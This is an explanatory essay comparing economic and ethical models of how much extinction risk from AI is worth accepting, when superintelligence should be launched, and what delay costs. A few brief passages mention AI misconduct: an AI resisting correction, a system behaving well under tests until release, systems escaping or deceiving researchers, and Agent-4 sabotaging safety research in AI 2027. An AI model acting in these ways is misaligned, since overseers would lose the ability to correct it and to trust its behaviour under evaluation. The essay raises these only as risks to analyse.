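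Rich and poor people would choose differently even if they had the same γ. At γ = 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and 13 to someone who consumes twice the average. In return for 10% growth, the first person should accept a hazard of up to 4% a year and the second less than 0.8%. Wealthy people would be the most cautious, but those who build AI may be exceptions. In the slides for a 2025 talk, Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are not very risk averse. Growiec and Prettner likewise suspect that the few politicians and company heads who will decide are unusually willing to take risks.

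The ceiling is the least certain part of this argument. Researchers estimate γ from choices about ordinary changes in income, and nobody has observed how much people enjoy being 55 times richer. New products might also raise the ceiling, as the economist Philip Trammell has argued. For example, nobody in 1800 could have bought antibiotics, however rich they were. Jones's second model deals with the most important such product, a longer life.

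### Infinite wealth and longer lives

In the second model, society either adopts AI permanently or never does. Adoption carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking, so he does not have to guess the actual risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The model counts people born in the future. The table shows the highest acceptable risk if AI brings 10% growth or an immediate "singularity" with infinite consumption, with and without a halving of the death rate.

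| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, which is one reason he prefers values above 1. When γ is 2, infinite consumption raises utility from 6 to 7, so it would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14%, if people otherwise stayed as rich as they are now. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would also raise utility towards 7. AI then adds only half as much utility as it would without that growth, and the acceptable risk falls to 7%.

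Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because their value is not subject to the ceiling that limits the value of extra consumption. The model discounts each future year by 1% plus the death rate, for a total of 2% without AI and 1.5% with it. A steady stream of good years is therefore worth 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 without AI and 1 ÷ 0.015 = 67 with it. A 25% risk of losing everything would reduce the expected value from 67 to 50, so longer lives alone justify a risk of up to 25%. Higher consumption adds the remaining few percentage points. Jones says that deaths prevented are "in the same units" as existential risk. A person who would otherwise die of cancer may reasonably accept some danger of dying from AI instead.

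In Jones's model, caring more about the distant future makes people more cautious if AI brings only wealth, as one might expect from Bostrom's argument about settling space. When Jones gives later years much more weight, the risk worth taking for infinite consumption at γ = 3 falls from 2.6% to 0.9%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 27% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer too and the population is permanently larger.

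The 91% depends on the assumption that ordinary medicine would never halve the death rate. If medicine would instead do so after 40 years, AI would only bring the improvement forward. Counting only the benefit of longer lives, the acceptable risk would then fall from 25% to about 14% at Jones's original discount rate, and from 91% to about 18% when later years get more weight. Both of these lower figures are still high.

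Jones also points out that his calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same danger in both cases. Many people think extinction is much worse, since nobody is left to rebuild or have children, so they would accept less risk than the table suggests.

### Why Growiec and Prettner find far lower limits

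Growiec and Prettner do a similar calculation and reach a much more cautious conclusion. In their main case, AI takes over the economy's decisions and raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. They set γ to 1.5 and the discount rate to 3%, and they do not count longer lives as a benefit. Under these assumptions, society should build the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. The limit rises to 45% when γ is 1 and falls to about 0.001% when γ is 2.

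They also consider an AI that does no harm at first, such as one that starts with good goals but resists correction when circumstances change. They find that if such an AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, society should build it only if extinction were at least 196 years away. If the hazard instead keeps rising as people get richer, they find that society should never build the AI. The 196-year threshold follows from the first finding. At a discount rate of 3%, everything that happens after 196 years makes up only about 0.28% of the value of the future, so losing it for certain is as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now. Anyone who rejects discounting future lives should therefore reject the threshold and not be reassured by it.

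Most of the gap between 0.28% and Jones's figures comes from the value of a year of life. Growiec and Prettner derive it from consumption measured as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, rather than from what people pay for safety. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, the minimum would be less than a dollar a year. At γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's 6. If v were 6 and everything else stayed the same, the limit would rise from 0.28% to about 16%.

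The lower limit might still be right. Growiec and Prettner note that people may be more willing to risk their own lives than the survival of humanity, since individuals can have children who outlive them. That is a reason to value avoiding extinction more than people's choices about their own lives imply. But 430 is about 70 times Jones's estimate, and a difference that large needs its own justification.

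They also ask how much consumption people would give up to remove the risk. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, people with γ = 1 would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, for ever. At 30% growth, living on an eighth of their income would put them only about seven years behind, but the first few years would be very hard, since someone on $40,000 would have to live on $5,000. Even if the risks were only 1% immediately and 1% fifty years later, people would give up at least 10% of their consumption. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

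### When more people count as a benefit

*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, by the pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024), takes a utilitarian position. In Jones's model, AI can reduce deaths, but the birth rate stays fixed. But harsimony thinks AI that could double the human lifespan could surely change the birth rate too, and might even create conscious digital people.

In Jones's model, infinite consumption and a halved death rate would justify a risk of about 30%. In harsimony's version, AI raising population growth from 1% to 2% a year would justify a risk of 52%. Even faster population growth can justify a risk above 100%, which makes no sense. A society that repeatedly accepts such gambles will also eventually destroy itself. If it takes a 52% risk five times, its chance of surviving is only 2.5%.

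To make the model more cautious, harsimony assumes that extra people add less value as the population grows. Replacing the number of people with its logarithm reduces the acceptable risk to 36%, and a more cautious formula reduces it to 8%. However, harsimony simplifies the logarithmic version by setting the starting population to 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the model gives no value to the people alive at the start. With 8 billion people at the start, doubling the population raises the logarithm from 22.8 to 23.5, which would justify a risk of only about 3%.

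Jones also sets the utility of being dead to zero, but this causes no such problem, because his answer depends only on the gap between being alive and being dead, which he sets from evidence about what people pay for safety. If people valued humanity's survival in addition to their own, and equally, v would be 12 instead of 6, and the break-even hazard in his first model would fall from 1.7% to 0.8% a year.

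### How much to spend on reducing the risk

If companies are going to build advanced AI anyway, governments must decide how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2025) addresses this question in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's output per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 per person comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year.

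He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by reducing economic activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. He does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

Even if people might be willing to pay $100,000 to remove a risk, they would be right to spend nothing if spending does not reduce it. Jones therefore models how much spending reduces the risk. In his baseline, AI carries a 1% extinction risk over the next ten years, and even unlimited spending could remove only half of it. Spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade.

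Because nobody knows these numbers, Jones also runs the model 10 million times with random values, including an extinction risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year. It is at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, where the risk is very low or spending does little to reduce it. Jones gives no weight to future generations in these runs. If he counts a future population as large as today's, the average rises to 18.4%.

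Jones's baseline result is hard to reconcile with his own value of life. Spending a year's GDP costs about $85,000 a person and reduces the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which at $10 million a life is worth only $25,000. The reason appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods, so it compares the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one. If both are measured in years, the baseline supports no spending until the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the survey estimate Jones cites in his slides, it supports spending roughly 8% of GDP a year.

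His broader conclusion may still hold after this correction, because some safety measures may work much better than his formula assumes. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would cost each American about $8,500, which is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points. In the same slides, Jones says it is easy to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion. One year of that spending would cost about $300 a person and be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by at least 0.003 percentage points. Safety researchers would have to show that they can achieve this, but it is a modest target.

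The $10 million figure is also less reliable for large risks than for small ones. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death would not necessarily pay $1 million to avoid a one-in-ten chance, since few people have that much. Poorer countries use lower values because their citizens can afford less. American spending would also protect people in other countries, but Jones does not count that benefit.

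### Growth without AI, and the chance to wait

Jones's first model in *The AI Dilemma* assumes that the economy stops growing once society switches the AI off. Tom Houlden's extension of the model, written for effective altruists, assumes ordinary growth of 2% a year when the AI is off. If γ is close to 1, AI brings 10% annual growth and the existential risk is 1% a year, this change reduces the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15, and the total risk from about 31% to 14%. The change makes little difference in most of Houlden's other cases.

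He also lets society pause before using the AI. In one version, a six-month pause lowers the later hazard from 1% a year to 0.95% or 0.9%, but delays growth of 30% a year. The pause is worthwhile only if γ is low and either the discount rate is also low or the hazard falls to 0.9%. Its effect on the value of the future ranges from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%.

Houlden then looks for the best length of pause, assuming that the hazard falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. His original results included a five-year pause, which reduced the hazard from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause, which reduced it to 0.27%. For higher values of γ, the best choice in those results was no pause. But in August 2025 he reported that his code had produced answers that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. He left the old table in place and published new code, and its results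 show that pausing is worthwhile in some further cases. The original pause lengths are therefore unreliable, and so is the original conclusion that pauses are seldom worthwhile. Houlden also warns that a pause would not make AI safer unless people used the time for safety work.

Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until further work can no longer reduce the risk. His second model leaves this option out, which can lead to the wrong decision even when every number in it is right. Suppose that γ is 2 and AI would raise growth to 10% without changing the death rate. The highest acceptable risk is then 4.9%. If the risk is 4% now but five years of safety work would reduce it to 1%, the three choices have these values on the model's scale:

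Never build: 325.

Build now: 328.

Build in five years: 336.

An analyst who compared only the first two options would approve an immediate launch, although waiting is worth considerably more. Models that choose a launch date include this third option and calculate how long the wait should be.

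## Calculating when to launch

Bostrom's heart patient must decide when to have the operation as well as whether to have it. A more skilful surgeon may be available next year, but the patient may die before then. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom looks for the best date to launch superintelligence in the same way, taking the person-affecting view throughout.

### Now or never

Bostrom starts without the option of waiting. The average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, the launch raises life expectancy when

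(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence leaves ageing untreated and people gain only 20 years, the limit is 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33%. If life after the launch is also better, so that each year is worth two years now, those 60 years count as 120 and the limit rises to 67%.

Like Jones's limits, these limits can mislead when waiting is possible. A 90% risk is below the 97% limit, but suppose a year of safety work could halve it to 45%. Waiting would then raise the average person's chance of being alive after the launch from 10% to almost 54%, allowing for deaths during the year.

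### How long to wait

The following model is a simplified version of Bostrom's. It ignores the value of life before the launch, which is small next to 1,400 years. People die at a constant rate m, so a fraction e^(−mt) of those now alive are still living after t years. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at rate s as safety work advances. Someone alive today therefore has this chance of reaching the world after a successful launch:

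e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀e^(−st))

When the risk has fallen to p, waiting a little longer has a cost and a benefit. People die at rate m who would have had a chance of 1 − p of surviving the launch, so the cost is m × (1 − p). The risk falls at rate s × p, which is the benefit. The best moment to launch is when the two are equal:

p = m ÷ (m + s)

Bostrom sets m at 1/40 a year, to match the 40 years the average person has left. With a starting risk of 50%, three rates of safety progress give these results.

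s = 0.5: launch when the risk reaches about 5%, after 4.7 years.

s = 0.1: launch when the risk reaches 20%, after 9.2 years.

s = 0.01: launch immediately, because the risk is already below 71%.

When s is 0.1, about 20% of people die during the wait. But the average person's chance of reaching the new world still rises from 50% to 64%, because the launch is much safer. When s is 0.01, a year's work lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, which is too little to make up for the deaths that year.

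Bostrom also counts the years people live before the launch, which hardly changes the answers. In his formula, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches (m − m₁) ÷ (m + s), where m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 a year. The table shows the waits his formula gives for different starting risks and rates of progress. The reductions are relative, so a 10% reduction takes a risk of 50% down to 45%.

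| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom concludes that long waits make sense only if the risk starts very high and safety work reduces it at a moderate or slow rate. If progress is fast, the work is soon done, and if progress is extremely slow, waiting does little to reduce the risk.

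A short wait does not mean that the launch is safe. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, his formula gives a wait of about nine years, after which launching still carries a 32% chance of killing everyone.

### Deaths in the first years

A constant death rate of 1/40 gives the right average for the years people have left, but it puts too many deaths in the near future. At that rate, 2.5% of people die each year, over three times today's rate of roughly 0.75%. Most people alive now are young or middle-aged and will probably die several decades from now, so fewer people would die during a short delay than in the model.

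With m at 0.75%, the simplified model gives much longer waits. The nine-year wait becomes nearly 20 years, and the risk at launch falls from 20% to 7%. When safety progress is very slow (s = 0.01), the model now gives a wait of 15 years instead of an immediate launch.

These figures err in the other direction, overstating the wait, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Babies born during the wait keep the death rate of the whole population down, but under this version of the person-affecting view they don't count. If, to use an invented figure, the death rate among people now alive doubled steadily over 20 years, the wait at s = 0.1 would be a little under 15 years. Bostrom's preference for short delays therefore depends partly on an assumption made for mathematical convenience.

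### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications. The table shows their effects for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, calculated using his formulas and original death rate.

| Assumptions | Wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Discount rate of 3% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Discount rate of 3%, life twice as good after launch | 6.7 years | 25% |
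| The same, with risk aversion | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting usually favours waiting because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. At a 3% annual rate, they are worth about 33 years today, while the 40 years people would otherwise have are worth about 18. A successful launch makes the rest of a person's life less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times as valuable, and the limit in the now-or-never model falls from 97% to 44%. If a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

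The better life would be after the launch, the shorter the optimal wait, but only up to a point. The wait would be 4.1 years if life became ten times as good, and 3.6 years if it became infinitely good. With benefits that large, almost all that matters is the chance of living to see them, and safety work still improves that chance.

Discounting can also favour an earlier launch if life afterwards is much better, because impatient people dislike waiting for it. If that life is infinitely good, the best wait is 9.1 years without discounting and 3.6 years with it.

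Bostrom uses a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.26, which he takes from studies of how people value longer lives. Someone with that coefficient would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. But without discounting, the same person would still accept a risk of up to 93% in the now-or-never model, because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40.

### A pause after AGI exists

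In the models so far, Bostrom assumes that developers could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. He then separates the years before anyone can build AGI from a pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety work to speed up once researchers have the real system, because they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. He expects progress to slow later, as the easier problems run out.

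In his scenarios, the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year before AGI exists. Once it does, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for a few weeks or months and 25% for about another year. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for several years, and by 2% a year after that. The simplified formula explains why he usually recommends a short pause. With the death rate he uses, waiting during these stages is worthwhile only if the risk is above the following levels.

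70% a year: 2%.

25% a year: 8%.

5% a year: 33%.

2% a year: 55%.

Suppose the fastest stage lasts four months and the next one a year. A risk of 20% would fall to about 13% after the fastest stage and to 10% after the next. Further waiting would reduce the risk too little, so the best pause is 16 months. If the risk started at 80%, it would still be about 40% after 16 months, and the pause should continue for another four years.

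Bostrom also considers speeding up development before AGI, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI would normally take five years, but the best launch date can be only 1.3 years away because developers reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

The strategy is risky because developers hurry to AGI and leave safety work until later. They might reach AGI early and then release it without a pause, and Bostrom himself notes that any company's lead over its rivals is only a few months. They would then have given up years of safety work for nothing. The strategy also assumes rapid safety progress, which requires researchers to study a very capable system without letting it escape or deceive them. In the *AI 2027* scenario, Agent-4 sabotages the research meant to make it safe.

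Death rates could also change around the time AGI arrives, and a rise would favour a shorter pause. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise is more likely than a sudden fall, because systems just short of AGI might help people make biological weapons or start wars, while new medicines would need years of trials.

Treatments for ageing would favour a longer delay before launching AGI, even before anyone had received them. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, without AGI. Waiting 50 years would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does now, so humanity would have time for much more safety work. This is a strong reason to find out what narrow AI can do for medicine before choosing a launch date. Bostrom calculates the effect of such treatments, but he does not estimate how likely they are or include that probability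 in his main results.

### Testing before launch

A fixed launch date makes little sense if researchers can learn how dangerous the system is while they work on it. In another model, Bostrom supposes that the risk when AGI first exists is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth, and the system fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk.

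The average of the seven starting risks is 50%. By the first test, safety work has reduced it to 40%. Passing the test lowers the estimate to about 24%, and failing raises it to about 64%. Several passes in a row justify an early launch, while repeated failures justify more work. Bostrom therefore recommends choosing a policy for responding to evidence rather than choosing a launch date.

He points out that the tests help only if the people in charge are willing to delay after a failure. The model also assumes that more dangerous systems fail more often. A system that recognised tests might behave well until its release, in which case passing would provide little reassurance. If the most dangerous systems were also the best at hiding the danger, passing could even make it more likely that a system was dangerous.

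### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date varies from person to person. In the simplified model with a 50% starting risk and s at 0.1, someone with 10 years left to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait 12.5 years. People with hard lives also have less to lose and more to gain from launching early. Jones's model gave a similar result for income, with poorer people accepting more danger in return for growth.

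Bostrom finds that the best launch date moves earlier if policy gives extra weight to people who are worse off, as the ethical theory of prioritarianism recommends. He says people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though they are younger, because their life expectancy is so much lower. Their being younger therefore doesn't mean they would prefer a later date.

Old people have fewer years left but have already had more, so whether they count as worse off depends on what we compare. Bostrom tests the idea that having lived longer weakens a person's claim to more years. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that lets them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it, and prefers to compare total lifespans, which are the same for both.

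Bostrom also discusses the view that about 70 years is a full life and that more years add little. On this view, older people would gain little from superintelligence while younger people could lose a lot, so the best launch date would be much later. He replies that people may think this only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Even now, many old people want to keep living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

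Caring about relatives might not change the average much, because grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake.

The argument for giving priority to poor people has a larger gap, because it assumes that they would receive the treatments, and many of them do not receive the medicines that exist today. Bostrom sets aside the question of who would benefit most. If the treatments reached poor countries 30 years late, many of the people whose needs justified the early launch would share its risk but die before they could benefit.

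### Killing 97% to save 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe in his models can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Critics noticed that the now-or-never calculation would therefore support killing 97% of humanity for certain if the other 3% could then live for slightly more than 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous. They add that the original gamble, a 97% chance of extinction, is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the surviving 3% could have children, while extinction leaves nobody.

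Bostrom replied that the 97% figure is only the risk below which a launch raises life expectancy, and that he never meant it as an acceptable risk. The later models exist because the simple one leaves out so much. He also argued that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results were the same. He added that some people object to very unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

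These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but they do not make the gamble more attractive. The later models also accept large risks. In the earlier example, where the best launch date leaves a 32% risk, the same calculation would support killing almost a third of humanity to give everyone else very long lives.

Another objection is that the models treat every failure as quick death, while superintelligence might leave people alive in permanent servitude or worse. If failure were as bad for them as success would be good, the risk at which it is best to launch would halve from 20% to 10% in the simplified model, and the wait would grow from 9 to 16 years. Bostrom says a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with people's) might instead leave many people alive and reasonably well, and that the acceptable probability of building one could then be higher than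 his figures suggest.

If the best wait is three years, someone repeating the calculation a year later would get a shorter wait, because the risk would have fallen in the meantime. Some readers overlooked this and worried that the models would recommend delay forever. Bostrom does see a danger of endless delay if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, because each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades.

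### Whether the result follows from the premise

The most common criticism is that the person-affecting view largely determines the answer in advance. If extinction is bad only because it shortens the lives of people now alive, and those people will die anyway without superintelligence, a large gamble is bound to look attractive. Critics say almost nobody holds this view. Most politicians, for instance, would surely call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive lived happily.

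Bostrom answered that he does not claim the view is correct. He thinks that it may be one part of a more complicated ethical position, and that philosophers normally work out what each part implies. He also argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. That is true, but a government can care less about future generations and still care whether there are any.

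Even limited concern for future generations changes the timing a lot. In the simplified model with a nine-year wait, people willing to give up a tenth of their own chance of a very long life to make humanity's survival more likely could wait about 19 years instead. The risk at launch would then fall from 20% to about 7%. The wait grows this much because delaying somewhat past the best date only slightly lowers people's own chance of a very long life, while the risk keeps falling.

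In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that analysts should weigh the benefits of superintelligence, but objects that Bostrom measures people's wellbeing instead of asking what they want. He expects most people would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, not a survey result, but Bostrom's measure of caution comes from studies of how people value longer lives, which may be a poor guide to how they feel about the end of humanity.

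Häggström is especially alarmed that launching immediately can be optimal in the models even when the risk is 95%. In the basic model, this happens only if safety work achieves nothing. A 5% chance of living 1,400 years then gives an expected 70 years of life, more than the 40 expected without AI. But if the risk fell by even 0.1% a year, the best wait would be 17 years.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of giving himself an excuse. If readers object to the reckless conclusions, Bostrom can say he was only exploring one moral view, although he chose to publish that analysis and leave the impersonal one for later. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that the paper never mentions consent. Bostrom discussed the difficulty of obtaining consent in his 2020 paper with Dafoe and Flynn, but the timing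 models don't include it.

Part of this dispute is about presentation. Bostrom states near the start that he considers only existing people, and at the end that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without repeating the restriction to existing people, and readers may remember the analogy better than the restriction. In a note added to an online version, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says he had planned to analyse the impersonal view too, but might never do so.

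### Waiting when other dangers threaten humanity

Bostrom cites a simple impersonal model that Damon Binder published in 2021. In this model, the downside of waiting is the chance that humanity dies out before the launch, rather than the deaths of individuals. Binder assumes that a successful launch would end the other existential risks and looks for the date that gives humanity the best chance of surviving both the wait and the launch.

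The mathematics is the same as in the simplified model above, except that m is now the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. If m is 0.1% and s is 0.1, humanity should launch when the risk from AI falls to 0.001 ÷ 0.101, or about 1%. If the risk starts at 50%, this takes 39 years.

Binder concludes that a government that cares mainly about its own people's survival, and sees a 1% yearly chance of destruction in a nuclear war, would launch AI at a risk of about 9%, far above the level that is best for humanity. If someone then published a safety technique that reduced the risk from 15% to 8%, the government might launch immediately. Publishing the technique could therefore make an existential catastrophe more likely, Binder notes, but only if the government would otherwise have waited until the risk was below 8% or never launched at all.

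In Binder's model, if the background risk never disappears, launching superintelligence eventually is always better than never launching it, however dangerous it is, because humanity would otherwise be certain to die out. This assumes that humanity can't make itself safe in any other way. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, humanity would have about 1,000 years on average to find another way.

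In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) tries to quantify those other dangers. He separates state risks, which accumulate for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, from step risks, which come with a particular event such as the invention of a dangerous technology. Asteroids and nuclear war are state risks, while superintelligence is a step risk.

McAleese uses Ord's estimates from *The Precipice* to calculate that the state risks add up to about 0.003% a year. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each carry a risk of about one in 1,000 per century, ten times the risk from all natural causes combined. He guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk, and that each year of research would lower this by about one percentage point. On these figures, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

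The table puts these figures into the simplified model, with a starting risk of 50% and s at 0.1.

| What waiting costs | Yearly rate | Best risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of individuals, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 20% | 9 years |
| Deaths of individuals, at today's rate | 0.75% | 7% | 20 years |
| Existential risk, in Binder's example | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |
| Existential risk, from McAleese's state risks alone | 0.003% | 0.03% | 74 years |

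Step risks from other new technologies are a much better reason to hurry. McAleese uses Ord's estimates of existential risk this century, which are one in 30 for engineered pandemics, one in 30 for unforeseen dangers caused by people, and one in 50 for other dangers caused by people. Together these come to about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. An aligned superintelligence might protect humanity from many of these dangers. Bostrom mentions defences against new biological weapons and help for countries trying to avoid war.

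McAleese suggests that accelerating AI might reduce the total risk if the other step risks are larger than the risk from AI. But totals for a century are a poor guide to the effect of a one-year delay. If a risk of 8% is spread evenly over 100 years, waiting a year adds about 0.09 percentage points. By his estimate, waiting that year also reduces AI risk by one percentage point, so the total falls by about 0.9 percentage points.

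That margin is much less secure than the 300-fold difference for state risks. McAleese says his guess about safety progress needs to be right only to within a factor of ten. This is accurate enough for comparing AI with asteroids and nuclear war. But if safety progress actually reduced AI risk by 0.1 percentage points a year, the reduction would almost exactly cancel the added risk from other technologies. Step risks are also unlikely to be spread evenly over time. If superintelligence could arrive just before a technology with a 3% risk and make that technology safe, a short delay could add three percentage points of risk at once.

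Developing superintelligence sooner, so that it arrives before other dangerous technologies, would leave less time to make it safe, which could cancel the benefit. McAleese therefore prefers a form of differential progress, in which humanity slows the dangerous technologies and speeds up protective ones while it waits for safer AI. He admits that countries would find this hard to coordinate.

AI also adds to some of the dangers that superintelligence might remove. If systems just short of AGI make biological weapons easier to build, as Bostrom fears, the yearly risk during a pause depends on when the pause begins. Pausing before such systems exist would leave the world about as dangerous as it was. Pausing just before the launch of superintelligence would leave people exposed to those systems throughout the pause, although that is also when Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest.

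## Estimating what slowing AI development costs

In the timing models, the main harm from waiting is the deaths that happen in the meantime. An analyst assessing a real slowdown (any deliberate reduction in the speed of AI development) has to count more than these deaths. Some benefits are delayed, and others are lost because the person who needed them has died or the pause has become permanent. A slowdown may also have side effects, such as moving AI research into military laboratories, that would matter even if it delayed no benefits.

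Suppose AI would have produced drugs for arthritis and cancer in 2030, and a two-year pause delays them until 2032. Someone with arthritis spends two more years in pain before getting treated, while someone with cancer who dies in 2031 never gets treated. If the pause never ends, the person with arthritis never gets treated either, and neither does anyone born later. The expected harm of the pause is therefore the deaths and suffering the drugs would have prevented in those two years, plus the further losses from a permanent pause multiplied by the probability of one.

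### What a year of waiting costs in lives

In *The costs of caution* (2023), the journalist Kelsey Piper describes how delaying AI could harm people, but she still wants slower development. She writes that about 150,000 people die every day, slightly fewer than in Bostrom's estimate, and that five million families bury a child under five each year. She thinks AI that could do scientists' work might give the world hundreds of millions of excellent biomedical researchers instead of tens of thousands, and that a cure for cancer expected in 2200 might then come within years. Faster AI may be the best hope her grandparents, who are in their nineties, have of living much longer, but she thinks the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe is too high.

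She does not calculate how much safer a delay would have to make AI to justify the deaths. By Bostrom's figures, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of the world's population. If a one-year delay led to all those deaths, it would save as many lives in expectation as it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.76 percentage points, for instance from 10% to 9.24%. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

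The 62 million is an upper limit, since AI could not prevent every death. If new treatments take ten years to spread, a one-year delay causes few extra deaths at first, but people who would have received the treatments later also wait an extra year, so the total is eventually the same. The total falls only if ordinary medicine would have caught up while the AI treatments were still spreading, or if something other than AI limits how quickly treatments arrive. For example, if clinical trials already had more promising drugs than they could test, a year without new ones might delay treatments by only six months.

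A delay causes no extra deaths if AI would have killed everyone or cured nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, rely on this point in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that a delay would lead to more deaths if superintelligence were safe, but argue that superintelligence would kill the people it was meant to save. This argument reduces the expected deaths from delay to zero for someone certain of disaster, but by only a tenth for someone who puts the risk at 10%.

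The table applies these reductions one after another, using invented percentages.

| Assumption added | Lives lost to a one-year delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 62 million | 0.76 points |
| AI would prevent only 60% of deaths | 37 million | 0.46 points |
| A year's delay in AI delays treatments by six months | 19 million | 0.23 points |
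| AI has a 20% chance of ending in disaster or curing nothing | 15 million | 0.18 points |

Counting years of life instead of lives can lower the figure again. If each person saved gained ten years, while extinction took 50 years from the average person, a cut of less than 0.04 points would be enough. If AI would stop ageing, people who died waiting for it would lose about as much as the victims of extinction, and the figure would stay at 0.18 points.

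Counting other harms of delay raises the figure. Piper mentions extreme poverty and the suffering of tens of billions of animals on factory farms. Lost income could matter as much as lost lives. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year for 40 years. A one-year delay would then leave people about 8% poorer in each later year. On Jones's formula for how much people value consumption, avoiding that loss is worth accepting about 1 percentage point of extinction risk if γ is 1, but only about 0.3 points if γ is 2, because at that value extra money soon stops adding much to people's lives.

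### What the time would buy

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), who led the large survey of AI researchers, argues that even a short delay would probably be useful. She was responding to people who feared extinction from AI but dismissed the idea of slowing it down. If a huge effort delayed AI by only a year or two, she says, safety research would continue during that time, relations between countries might improve, and the public might change its mind and allow more time. Opinions about Covid, for example, changed very quickly in February 2020. Each year of delay also gives humanity eight billion person-years, and people would need to use only a tiny part of that time well.

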